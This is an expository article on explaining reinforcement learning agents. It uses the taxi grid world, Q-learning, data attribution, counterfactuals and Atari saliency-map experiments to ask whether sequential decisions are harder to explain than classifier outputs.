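# Explaining reinforcement learning agents: why it is harder than explaining supervised models, and what symbolic mappings and belief heatmaps show

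## Background: classifiers, agents and what counts as an explanation

Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to make the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents understandable to people. Such an agent is a program that repeatedly acts on an environment, receives a reward (a number) after each action, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. These agents play video games and control robots. When a large neural network picks the actions, even the engineers who trained it cannot tell from the network why it chose one action over another. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that agents often go unused in the real world because their behaviour is hard to predict and verify.

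*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that builders of expert systems, rule-based advisory programs that predate these networks, long regarded the ability to justify a decision as essential for deployment. Work on explaining agents came later and was sparse at first. One early example is a 2009 method by Khan, Poupart and Black for explaining policies in Markov decision processes, the mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. A programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, shaped the modern field. Much of the early progress concerned classifiers, which make one decision at a time, but the programme later widened to other tasks, including reinforcement learning. By October 2026, another survey titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) had reviewed more than 250 papers.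 Many of the methods in those papers still derive from tools built for classifiers.

### What an explanation of a classifier delivers

A classifier is a typical product of supervised learning. People supply examples labeled with the right answers, and training produces a function $f$ that takes one input $x$ and returns one label $y$, or a probability for each label. For example, a classifier might label a photograph "husky", and that answer has no effect on the next photograph. Explaining the answer usually means identifying which parts of $x$ produced $y$, and three ways of doing this recur throughout the literature.

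LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, works by experiment. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate it with a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. LIME makes many altered copies of the record, each with some entries removed, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily than distant ones and allowing only a few entries into the sum. The fitted weights are the explanation: sneezing and headache speak for flu, the absence of fatigue against it. Formally, LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

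$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far $g$ departs from $f$ near $x$, $\pi_x$ sets how quickly "near" fades out, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The weights hold only in the neighbourhood of $x$, and if $f$ bends sharply even there, no weighted sum will match it. The choice of parts matters too. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of important patches can explain that. The fitting step also brings in uncertainty of its own, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates, so the weights themselves need checking.

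Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the input features as the team and the prediction as the winnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a flu probability of 0.1 when it knows nothing about the patient, 0.4 when it knows only of the sneezing, 0.3 when it knows only of the headache, and 0.9 when it knows of both. Sneezing adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.45. Headache adds 0.2 or 0.5, so its share is 0.35. The shares sum to 0.8, which is exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. For a set $F$ of features the general formula is

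$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

where $f(S)$ is the model's expected output when it knows only the features in $S$.

Lundberg and Lee set three conditions for dividing credit among features. The shares must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. Among explanations that take the form of a sum, only Shapley values meet all three. LIME in its usual settings does not, but Lundberg and Lee derive a weighting of the altered copies under which the same regression yields Shapley values. The number of feature subsets to consider doubles with every added feature, so in practice programs estimate the values from samples. Researchers still use Shapley values, and *A Video Is Not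 Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) presents them as a convincing way to attribute a model's output to its input.

A saliency map is a heatmap over the current input that marks the parts to which the output is most sensitive. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute one for an image classifier by taking the derivative of a class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to every pixel. A large derivative means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the score a lot. The map shows the size of the derivative at each pixel, using the largest value across the colour channels, and takes only one backward pass through the network to produce. To test whether the bright regions fall on the object, Simonyan and colleagues turned the maps into bounding boxes and entered a 2013 contest in locating objects. Their network, trained only on image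 labels and not on boxes, had an error rate of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had trained on the location task. The maps therefore carry information about where the object is, but they don't explain why the network is sensitive to those pixels.

### The taxi world

The example agent throughout is a taxi that drives on a five-by-five grid. Dietterich (2000) introduced the task in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. Four squares are named Red, Green, Yellow and Blue. In each episode, the taxi starts on a random square and must pick up a passenger from one named square and deliver them to another. The map below is from the Farama Foundation's *Taxi*, a maintained software version of the task. Vertical bars are walls, and the taxi can cross colons.

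```
+---------+
|R: | : :G|
| : | : : |
| : : : : |
| | : | : |
|Y| : |B: |
+---------+
```

The taxi has six actions: north, south, east, west, pickup and putdown. Every action deducts 1 point, a delivery adds 20, and a pickup or putdown in the wrong place brings a penalty of 10. Driving into a wall leaves the taxi where it was and still deducts 1 point. (The Farama Foundation's version doesn't deduct the point for the delivering action, so its totals are one point higher.) The taxi can be on any of 25 squares, the passenger can be in any of five places, including the taxi, and there are four destinations, which gives 500 possible situations. The task is useful because it is small enough for a person to work out the right move by hand and check an explanation against it. *Why?* (2021), which presents a tool for questioning trained agents, describes the domain as widely used for demonstrating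 explanation methods.

### How the agent learns

Each of the 500 situations in the taxi world is a state, meaning the full situation of the environment. An observation is what the agent sees of the state. The taxi agent sees the whole state, but an agent in a card game sees only its own hand, even though the other players' hands are also part of the state. At each step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. The policy is the rule that turns a state or observation into an action, and a trajectory is a sequence of states, actions and rewards.

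A Markov decision process describes this loop mathematically, using a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent does not know these probabilities or rewards in advance and has to learn by acting.

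Many agents learn by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward to expect after taking that action and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s, a \,\big].$$

Saying that an agent "expects" something is shorthand for numbers such as Q-values and does not imply that the agent has a mind. If the Q-values are correct, the best policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

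Q-learning is a method for finding them. A history page of Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, traces it to Watkins's doctoral thesis, and the first rigorous proof that it works to Watkins and Dayan in 1992. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, 3,000 entries for the taxi. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it corrects one entry:

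$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a better informed one. The better informed estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets what fraction of this gap each update closes.

A taxi is one square south of Red, where a passenger is waiting to go to Blue. Early in training, the table holds 0 for going north from this square and 2 for the best action at Red. The taxi goes north and receives a reward of $-1$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimate based on this move is $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$. This is 0.8 above the current entry, so the entry rises by half that amount, from 0 to 0.4. If the taxi makes the same move again before anything else changes, the entry rises to 0.6. Updates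 like these carry the reward for the delivery back along the route, one step at a time.

The entry's final value depends on the discount factor. Dietterich calculates the value of this state without discounting. A move to Red, a pickup, seven moves to Blue and a putdown give a total reward of −10, and the delivery adds 20, so the state's value is +10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delivery reward shrinks to about 7.7 because it comes nine steps later, and the state's value is only about 1.24. The table's entries converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate falls on a suitable schedule.

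Even correct Q-values may not determine which route the agent takes. Once the passenger is aboard at Red, the agent can reach Blue in seven moves by going either south or east first, so the two actions have the same Q-value. Dietterich points out that the best policies differ only in how they break such ties.

A table of Q-values is infeasible when the observation is a screen of pixels, so a deep Q-network instead uses a neural network that maps the observation to a Q-value for each action. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one by applying Q-learning updates to random samples of stored past experience.

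### Local and global, built-in and post-hoc, persuasive and faithful

A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as the taxi's move north from the square below Red. A global explanation describes the whole policy, such as fetching the passenger and then delivering them. Researchers also separate explanations by when they arise. A built-in (or intrinsic) explanation comes from a policy people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. A post-hoc explanation, such as the local ones LIME produces, is made after training and does not change the agent.

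A more important distinction is between explanations that persuade and explanations that are faithful, meaning that they match what actually produced the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME for both. To test faithfulness, they trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any one input, so the correct explanation was known, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those features. To test the effect on trust, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it labelled animals by the snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students with training in machine learning, first without explanations and then with the image regions LIME highlighted. The explanations rightly lowered trust. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a possible cue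 rose from 12 to 25.

Some systems learn to explain an agent's actions by imitating explanations that people have written for such actions. Their output can easily read well without any connection to the computation that chose the action. Milani and colleagues warn against explanations that are plausible but not valid, because any trust they win is unfounded. A reader's approval of an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it is faithful. Faithfulness is also harder to check for agents than for classifiers, because nobody has a list of the features that a deep Q-network used.

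### Three questions about one move

The trained taxi is back on the square below Red, with the passenger at Red and the destination at Blue, near the bottom of the map. It goes north, away from Blue. Someone watching could ask three different questions.

Saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values are meant to show which parts of the input mattered. Milani and colleagues observe that these classifier tools apply directly to an agent if one treats the state as the input and the action as the label. Before pickup, a faithful explanation of a well-trained taxi agent marks the positions of the taxi and the passenger. It gives the destination no weight because, as Dietterich notes, the destination cannot affect any decision until the passenger is aboard.

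*What did the agent expect to follow?* It expected a pickup, a drive of seven squares and a putdown at Blue. The destination is a large part of this answer, although it had no influence on the choice of move. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) addresses the question with belief maps. A belief map is a table drawn as a heatmap. It shows, for each state-action pair, the discounted number of future visits that the agent's learning has built into a Q-value. The agent has to build the table while it trains, so a belief map is not strictly a post-hoc explanation.

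Symbolic mappings aim to explain an agent's choice with a rule in human words, such as "a putdown works only if the passenger is in the taxi." In *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), the user supplies concepts, which are true-or-false statements about a state, such as "passenger in taxi", and a small classifier learns to detect each one. The user then proposes an alternative, called a foil, such as driving straight to Blue. The method runs the foil in the agent's own model of the task, finds the action that fails, and looks for a concept that the action requires but that is false at that point. In this example, the putdown at Blue would fail because "passenger in taxi" is false.

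## Arguments that sequential decisions are harder to explain

LIME and saliency maps work on the taxi agent without any changes. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) acknowledge this in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* before they list any differences between agents and classifiers. They say both are opaque because they use neural networks. An argument that agents are harder to explain therefore needs a reason other than the network.

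*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) suggests three possible reasons why so few papers on explanation deal with agents: credit assignment, delayed reward, and training data that are not independent. Other researchers point to the lack of a correct label for each action, the number of things that need explaining, and alternatives that the agent could never reach. Some of these difficulties are weaker than they sound, and some also apply to classifiers.

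### Late rewards and missing labels

The taxi's reward for a delivery comes long after the first moves that made it possible. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions contributed to a later reward. Q-learning solves it by passing value back along the route, but each table entry is a single number that combines the reward for the delivery with the penalty for driving. Yau and colleagues prove that the separate amounts cannot be recovered from Q-values alone.

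*Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, Bekkemoen's (2023) review of 189 studies, contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, where feedback on a prediction is immediate. A reinforcement learning agent may receive no feedback on many of its decisions and has to weigh their long-term consequences, which tools for classifiers were not designed to explain. According to Baier and colleagues, feature attribution can show which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle what follows.

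Krajna and colleagues call an explanation reactive if it deals only with the present moment and proactive if it refers to the anticipated future. If a self-driving car stops, a reactive explanation is that a pedestrian appeared in front of it, and a proactive one is that the car would otherwise have hit the pedestrian. They class LIME and Shapley values as reactive. *From Features to Actions* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents built on language models, which work through a series of observations, reasoning steps and calls to outside tools. It proposes explaining the whole trajectory rather than the influence of single features.

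Gajcin and Dusparic also look for causes in the past. In their example, an agent on a grid must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour, and the explanation for a step to the right is that the agent picked up the blue key earlier. This argument is weak if the state includes the key the agent holds, because the policy then needs nothing from the past and an ordinary saliency map could mark the key. The past becomes a separate problem only when the observation leaves out something the agent has to remember. The future is harder to account for because no part of the current input contains it.

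Sequential decisions are also harder to explain because they lack labels. Anyone can see from the photograph that a classifier is wrong to call a husky a wolf, but nobody gives an agent the right action for each state. To find out whether the taxi should have gone east, someone has to work out what would have followed from each move. This is easy on a five-by-five grid. *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, a report by Baier, Keane and colleagues on a 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, cites a much harder case, move 37 by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Although the rules of Go are simple and public, the move looked like a mistake at first and only later like a brilliant idea.

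The missing label makes an action harder to judge, but not harder to explain. One can ask why AlphaGo favoured move 37 without knowing whether the move was good. Ties, such as the taxi's choice between south and east at Red, are more awkward because the true explanation may be that the program chose arbitrarily. The seminar participants expected it to be hard to give users an acceptable explanation in such cases.

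### Data that the agent produces itself

Supervised learning usually assumes that training examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution. But the taxi's next state depends on where it just drove, and as its policy improves, it visits some squares more often and others hardly at all.

This matters for any explanation tool that relies on a training set. Data attribution is a clear example. It explains a model's behaviour by tracing it back to the training examples that produced it, ideally by removing an example, training again and seeing what changes. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, describe why the existing methods break down for an agent that collects data while it learns:

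- Retraining without each example is too expensive.
- Some cheaper methods assume that training minimised the error on a fixed dataset, and an agent never has one.
- Other methods follow the network's weights from update to update, but they miss a second route of influence. A record changes the policy, the changed policy collects different records, and those change the policy again. Errors from ignoring this loop may grow exponentially.

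Hu and colleagues avoid the loop by looking at one round of training at a time. They work with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts a policy network directly. In each round, the agent fills a buffer with records of its experience and then trains on that buffer. Within the round the data are fixed, so attribution makes sense again. The influence of record $z_i$ is

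$$I_i = \sum_{j} \big\langle \nabla_\theta f(\theta_j),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_j, z_i) \big\rangle,$$

where the sum runs over the training steps that use the record, $\theta_j$ stands for the network's weights at step $j$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the objective that PPO maximises, and $f$ measures the behaviour in question. For a single decision, $f$ is the log-probability of that action in that state. For overall performance, it is an estimate of how much reward the policy will collect. A positive score means that training on the record pushes the weights in a direction that raises $f$.

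Each record includes an advantage estimate, a guess at how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, the most harmful records tended to have badly wrong estimates, often with the wrong sign, so that a poor action looked like a good one. In a driving simulator, Hu and colleagues traced how an agent learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records paired slowing down with a positive estimate, whatever the traffic. Later, they came from situations similar to the one being explained. Near the end, most influence scores were close to zero and dominated by noise.

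Removing harmful records in every round allowed the agents to match standard training in 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds. Removing records at random made training worse, so the gain came from choosing which records to remove. The savings may be somewhat overstated, because Hu and colleagues tried several discard rates and reported the best. When they trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to produce less toxic text, the filter cut the running time to about a quarter. These results show that the scores are informative, but not what the agent would have become without a given record. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can't be clearly interpreted in that way.

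Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, take on that question. They define a record's influence as

$$f(\tilde{\theta}_T) - f(\theta_T),$$

where $\theta_T$ stands for the final weights and $\tilde{\theta}_T$ for the weights that would result from removing one use of the record and replaying the rest of training, including the changes in what the agent goes on to collect. Their method estimates this difference without the replay. In a lunar landing game, they found records that looked harmful within a single round but helped in the long run.

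Liu and colleagues' estimate combines the record's effect through later weight updates with its effect through later data collection. To compare these effects, they trained two simulated robots for two consecutive rounds, removed groups of records, retrained, and measured how well each method predicted the results. A score that ignores both later effects reached rank correlations of 0.06 and 0.14 on the two robots. The full estimate reached 0.19 and 0.22, and dropping the data-collection part changed these figures by no more than 0.001.

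This weakens the argument from self-produced data, at least over short stretches of training. Almost all of the improvement came from tracking later weight updates, which classifiers also have, rather than from tracking the loop from policy to data and back, which distinguishes agents. But two rounds give the loop little time to have an effect, and Liu and colleagues leave open when it might dominate. With correlations of about 0.2, even the better method only weakly predicts the effect of removing data. Filtering with it still reduced the experience needed to match standard training by an average of 42.8 per cent over six tasks, although on two of them the extra computation made training slower overall.

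### More things to explain

Baier and colleagues divide what may need explaining into the sequence of decisions, the algorithm behind them and the environment. For the taxi, someone might ask why it went north, picked up the passenger and then turned south, why this learning rate and amount of exploration led to this particular table, or why the taxi loses a point for each move. The objective may also need explaining, since it can be a reward function, a state to reach or a pattern of behaviour over time. If the agent abandons a plan halfway through, perhaps because its model left out a road closure, that needs explaining too.

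A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar found that the usual split between local and global explanations is too coarse for agents, because explanations vary both in how many states they cover and in how much time they cover. "The taxi goes north here" covers one state and one step. "From here it will fetch the passenger and drive to Blue" covers one starting state and ten steps. "It never tries a pickup on an unnamed square" covers hundreds of states but only one step in each.

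A longer list of questions doesn't make each question harder, and some of the questions also apply to classifiers, which have a learning algorithm and an objective too. But classifiers don't have an environment that responds to their outputs over time.

### Counterfactuals that obey the rules

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the explanation might be that it would have approved the same application with a higher income. Gajcin and Dusparic trace the standard recipe to Wachter and colleagues (2017), who search for an altered input $x'$ that minimises

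$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term is small when the model's output for $x'$ is close to the desired output $y'$. The second is small when $x'$ is close to the original input $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

A hypothetical situation can closely resemble an agent's actual one and still be impossible for the agent to reach. Suppose the taxi is on the square below Red with the passenger aboard, drives south towards Blue, and someone asks why it didn't go north. One answer is that it would have gone north if the destination had been Red. Only the destination differs, but no action in the game changes it. Now suppose the passenger is still waiting at Red and someone asks why the taxi goes north and not south. With the passenger aboard, south would have been one of the two best moves, and the taxi can bring that situation about in three actions: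 north, pickup, south. Gajcin and Dusparic make the same point with chess. They show a position that a standard search method produced to explain when a certain move would be best. It looks very similar to the original position, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other.

They conclude that such a counterfactual is useless to the person asking. That is right if the person wants advice, as a rejected applicant does, but less convincing if the person is an engineer who wants to know what the policy depends on. "It would have gone north if the destination had been Red" is true and informative even if the taxi can never reach that state.

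Gajcin and Dusparic describe two existing methods for explaining agents, both of which generate altered game screens. Olson and colleagues (2019) take the internal code that the policy network computes from the screen, search for a nearby code that leads to a different action, and use a second network to draw the corresponding screen. Huber and colleagues (2023) group screens by the action the agent would take, such as moving left or right, and train a network to turn a screen from one group into a similar screen from another. Their method doesn't need access to the agent's internals. Both methods change only what is on the screen and don't account for how many moves separate the two situations.

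Gajcin and Dusparic want to widen the idea of a counterfactual. Besides features of the state, it could change the agent's goal, its preference among objectives such as speed and safety, an outside event, or the social rules it must follow. The outcome could be a different action, plan or policy, which makes fifteen combinations of change and outcome. In one example, a taxi takes a passenger on a detour. The explanation is that the taxi is on its way to collect someone else, and would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to deliver the current passenger first.

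The explanation in this example is faithful only if the agent has a goal that can change while everything else stays the same. Dietterich's hierarchical taxi agent comes close to having one, because it learns separate subtasks for fetching and delivering. An agent with a single Q-table has no separate component for its goal. Giving it a different goal would mean changing the rewards and retraining it, which would produce a different agent.

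People also rarely state the alternative they have in mind. The Dagstuhl report points out that "Why did you open the door?" could mean "instead of leaving it closed" or "instead of opening the window". Many explanation methods need this alternative, called the foil, before they can start. The participants suggested guessing it from small changes to the action, offering a fixed list, or asking the user.

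### Numbers and words

Krajna and colleagues describe human knowledge as a web of connected facts and a trained model's knowledge as numbers, vectors and pixels. An explanation has to link the two. Some links are direct, but others need an intermediate step, such as grouping pixels into an object a person would recognise. The right link also depends on the listener, since a doctor may want medical terms and a patient may want everyday ones.

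Image classifiers also compute with pixels and vectors, but agents add a mismatch in scale between the decisions they make and the ones people ask about. Gajcin and Dusparic note that a passenger is unlikely to ask why a self-driving car turned the wheel slightly, but may well ask why it took a certain route. The agent chooses each small turn, and a route consists of thousands of them. The policy may contain nothing that corresponds to the route as a whole. Sreedharan and colleagues address the vocabulary problem by letting the user supply the words.

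### Separating networks, sequences and rewards

Deep reinforcement learning combines a neural network, a sequence of decisions and learning from reward, so it is hard to tell which of them causes which difficulty in explaining an agent. The comparison below covers three simpler kinds of system, each of which lacks at least one of these components. It is based on how the systems work, not on experimental results.

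A contextual bandit learns from reward but does not make a sequence of connected decisions. For example, a news site picks one headline for each visitor and earns a point for a click. Its choice has no effect on who visits next. The Dagstuhl participants similarly did not count a plain bandit, which is like a row of slot machines with fixed odds, as a sequential problem, but they did count one whose odds drift over time.

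A policy trained by imitation makes sequential decisions but learns by supervision. For example, one could record a human taxi driver and train a classifier to predict the driver's action in each state. A planner with a known model also makes sequential decisions, without any learning. In the taxi world, it uses the map and the rules to search for the best route.

| Difficulty | Contextual bandit | Imitation | Planner |
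|---|---|---|---|
| Late reward | Absent | Absent from training, but moves still serve later ends | Present, but the search works through the future explicitly |
| No correct label | Present | Absent: the driver's action is the label | Present, but on small tasks the planner can compute the best action |
| Self-produced data | Partly present | Absent from training | Absent |
| More things to explain | Reward and learning method | Trajectory and environment | Trajectory, environment, objective and search |
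| Reachable alternatives | Absent | Present | Present, and the model can check them |
| Gap between numbers and words | Depends on the representation | Depends on the representation | Small if people wrote the model in readable terms |

Some of the data problem comes from learning by reward alone, as the bandit example shows. The site records only how its chosen headline performed, not how the others would have done. Deleting an early record may change which headlines the site shows later, and so which records it collects. The visitors stay the same, however, whereas changing a taxi's policy also changes the states it encounters.

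Ordinary data attribution works with imitation, because the dataset is fixed before training starts. The new problem is that the network may copy a move without the purpose behind it. The human driver went north to fetch the passenger, but the network may have learned only that drivers go north in states like this one. A faithful explanation of the network's move would then mention no purpose.

The planner is the most revealing case because its decisions are easier to explain than the Q-learning taxi's, even though both face the same delayed reward. The planner compares specific routes as it searches and can store them, while a Q-table stores only the expected total reward for each action in each state. Much of the difficulty that people attribute to sequential decisions therefore seems to come from a learning method that discards the future steps its totals summarize.

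Planners are not transparent, though. The planning group at Dagstuhl noted that users may need explanations of the search tree, the rules of thumb that guide the search and the reasons for replanning, among other things. A plan can have hundreds or thousands of steps. Some planners sample possible futures at random, so they may recommend different actions for the same situation on different runs.

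### What makes agents easier to explain

In one respect, agents are easier to study than classifiers. Many of them train in a simulator, so an investigator can return to a state, force a different action and watch what happens. The Dagstuhl group on simulation argued that simulators are causal models of their domain and already offer a form of explanation. An investigator can run both the chosen plan and the rejected one to see where the rejected one went wrong. Even if the simulator's inner workings are hidden, they can test how sensitive the reward is to a change of plan. With access to the simulator's state, they can also estimate when key events are likely to occur, or make a short video of an interesting moment.

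Gajcin and Dusparic see a similar advantage for counterfactuals. A counterfactual for a loan model may have the applicant get a master's degree without getting any older, because nothing in the model links education to age. To rule this out, someone usually has to work out the causal links by hand. A simulator has them built in, so any situation an agent reaches through legal actions is consistent with them.

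Replay has limits because a simulator of a real street is an approximation, and chance events or hidden information can make one run unrepresentative. What happens can also differ from what the agent expected. If the taxi's Q-values are wrong, forward simulation shows where its policy leads, but not the mistaken expectations that made the taxi choose the move.

The other advantage is that people readily make sense of behaviour in terms of goals. "It is fetching the passenger" conveys more to them than a table of 3,000 numbers. Baier and colleagues observe that everyday users are more willing to attribute agency to systems that make a sequence of decisions. Explanations may therefore need to refer to an agent's intentions, beliefs and capabilities, but users may also treat the system as more human than it is. The seminar participants also warned, based on human psychology, that people can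 justify a choice convincingly even when the justification doesn't match what they chose.

In Krajna and colleagues' self-driving car example, the proactive explanation ends with the claim that the car didn't want to injure the pedestrian. Nothing in the example supports that claim, since a policy that brakes for any object within a certain distance would have stopped the car in the same way. Placing an empty cardboard box on the road in a simulator could help distinguish the two possibilities, because braking hard for the box protects nobody.

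## Experiments with saliency heatmaps borrowed from image classification

Putting a cardboard box on the road tests an agent by changing what it observes. A saliency map is made similarly, by altering a few pixels at a time and recording how much the agent's output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) designed such a method for agents that play Atari games from the screen, in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*.

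Researchers had already made gradient maps of such agents, using the technique Simonyan and colleagues applied to photographs. Greydanus and colleagues found these maps poor, because a gradient responds to any tiny change in pixels, including changes that would never appear in a game. Covering part of the screen with a grey square has a different flaw, since it adds edges and a colour that were not there before. Greydanus and colleagues instead blurred a small patch, which removes detail and adds little.

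### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

Their agents used a network with two outputs, an actor that scores each action and a critic that estimates the total discounted future reward. The network also has a memory that carries information from earlier frames.

To make a map, the program takes the current frame $I_t$ and a blurred copy of it, $B_t$. It then picks a point $(i,j)$ and shifts the frame towards the blurred copy around that point only:

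$$\tilde{I}_t = I_t + m_{ij} \odot (B_t - I_t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and $m_{ij}$ is a soft-edged spot that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it. The result is the original frame with one smudge. If the smudge lands on the ball in Pong, the ball's position becomes less certain. The program runs the network on the smudged frame and measures the change in the action scores:

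$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\|^2.$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the list of action scores before the network converts them into probabilities, $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the latest frame smudged. In an invented example, three actions score 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 on the clean frame and 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1 on the smudged one. The scores change by 0.8, 0.4 and 0, so the saliency of that point is half the sum of the squared changes, (0.64 + 0.16)/2 = 0.4. The program repeats this at every fifth pixel across and down, which takes 256 runs of the network for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. A second map, for the critic, uses the squared change in the value estimate instead.

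### What the maps seemed to show

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. Greydanus and colleagues watched it play and first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. They changed their minds after seeing the saliency maps. As the ball approached, almost nothing was salient except the agent's own paddle, and after the shot almost nothing except the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves.

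That may be right, but another explanation is possible. The formula smudges only the latest frame, so the network's memory still holds the ball's earlier positions. If the network can work out the ball's path from memory, the ball will look unimportant on the map even if the agent depends on it heavily. Greydanus and colleagues tried to measure the role of memory by shrinking the stored values by 1 per cent. The effect was largest just before the ball met the paddle, although they acknowledge that the policy may be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

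In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it. The critic's map lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit for the next 70 frames. In Space Invaders, the actor's map marked one alien before the agent shot at it, which looked like aiming. The maps were also useful for agents that played badly. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents showed no sensitivity to the ghosts, so Greydanus and colleagues checked the reward and found that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty.

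They also ran one test in which they knew what the maps should show. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's most likely move, and trained new agents to predict that move. Control agents got random hints. The two kinds of agent played indistinguishably, but in all three games the hint pixels were bright on the maps only for the agents that relied on them. This is good evidence that the method can find a dominant cue, but the case was easy because the cue sat in its own corner and the agents learned by imitation from labelled examples, as a classifier does.

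### Testing the stories by changing the game

People proposed the tunnel and aiming explanations after looking at a saliency map. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how often researchers tested such explanations. It surveyed 90 papers that cited work on saliency maps for agents and found 46 claims, from 11 papers, that used a map as evidence about an agent. All 46 treated bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps. Some claims were hardly testable, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

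Atrey and colleagues proposed a fixed form for every claim: a set of concepts $X$ is salient, so the agent has learned a representation $R$, which results in behaviour $B$. For the tunnel, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in steering the ball towards it. If that is true, moving the tunnel should move the bright region with it.

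To move the tunnel, they used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that let an experimenter set the position of every object. The game then draws the new screen by its own rules, whereas a blur or a mask produces screens that the game could never show, and the network's output on those may mean little. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and tested three claims with three kinds of saliency map, including the blur method.

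The tunnel claim failed because the tunnel's saliency depended on where it was on the screen. Shifting the bricks to the left made the tunnel less salient, and shifting them to the right made it more salient. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. These results rule out a general skill of spotting tunnels, but the agent may still have aimed at tunnels in the places where they usually appeared during training. Counting how often the ball went into the moved tunnel would have settled that more directly, but the experiment measured only saliency.

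In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own figure, possibly because the agent used the score to guide its route. The game is deterministic, so the same score tends to come up at the same point. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. All four changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. So the score did matter to the agent, which is consistent with its brightness on the map. But the score stayed about equally bright whether an alteration affected reward a lot or a little. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, and only one of the four results was statistically significant.

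The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. This had seemed plain from the videos. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When Atrey and colleagues deliberately moved the enemies, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04, which suggests that viewers had mostly imagined the pattern.

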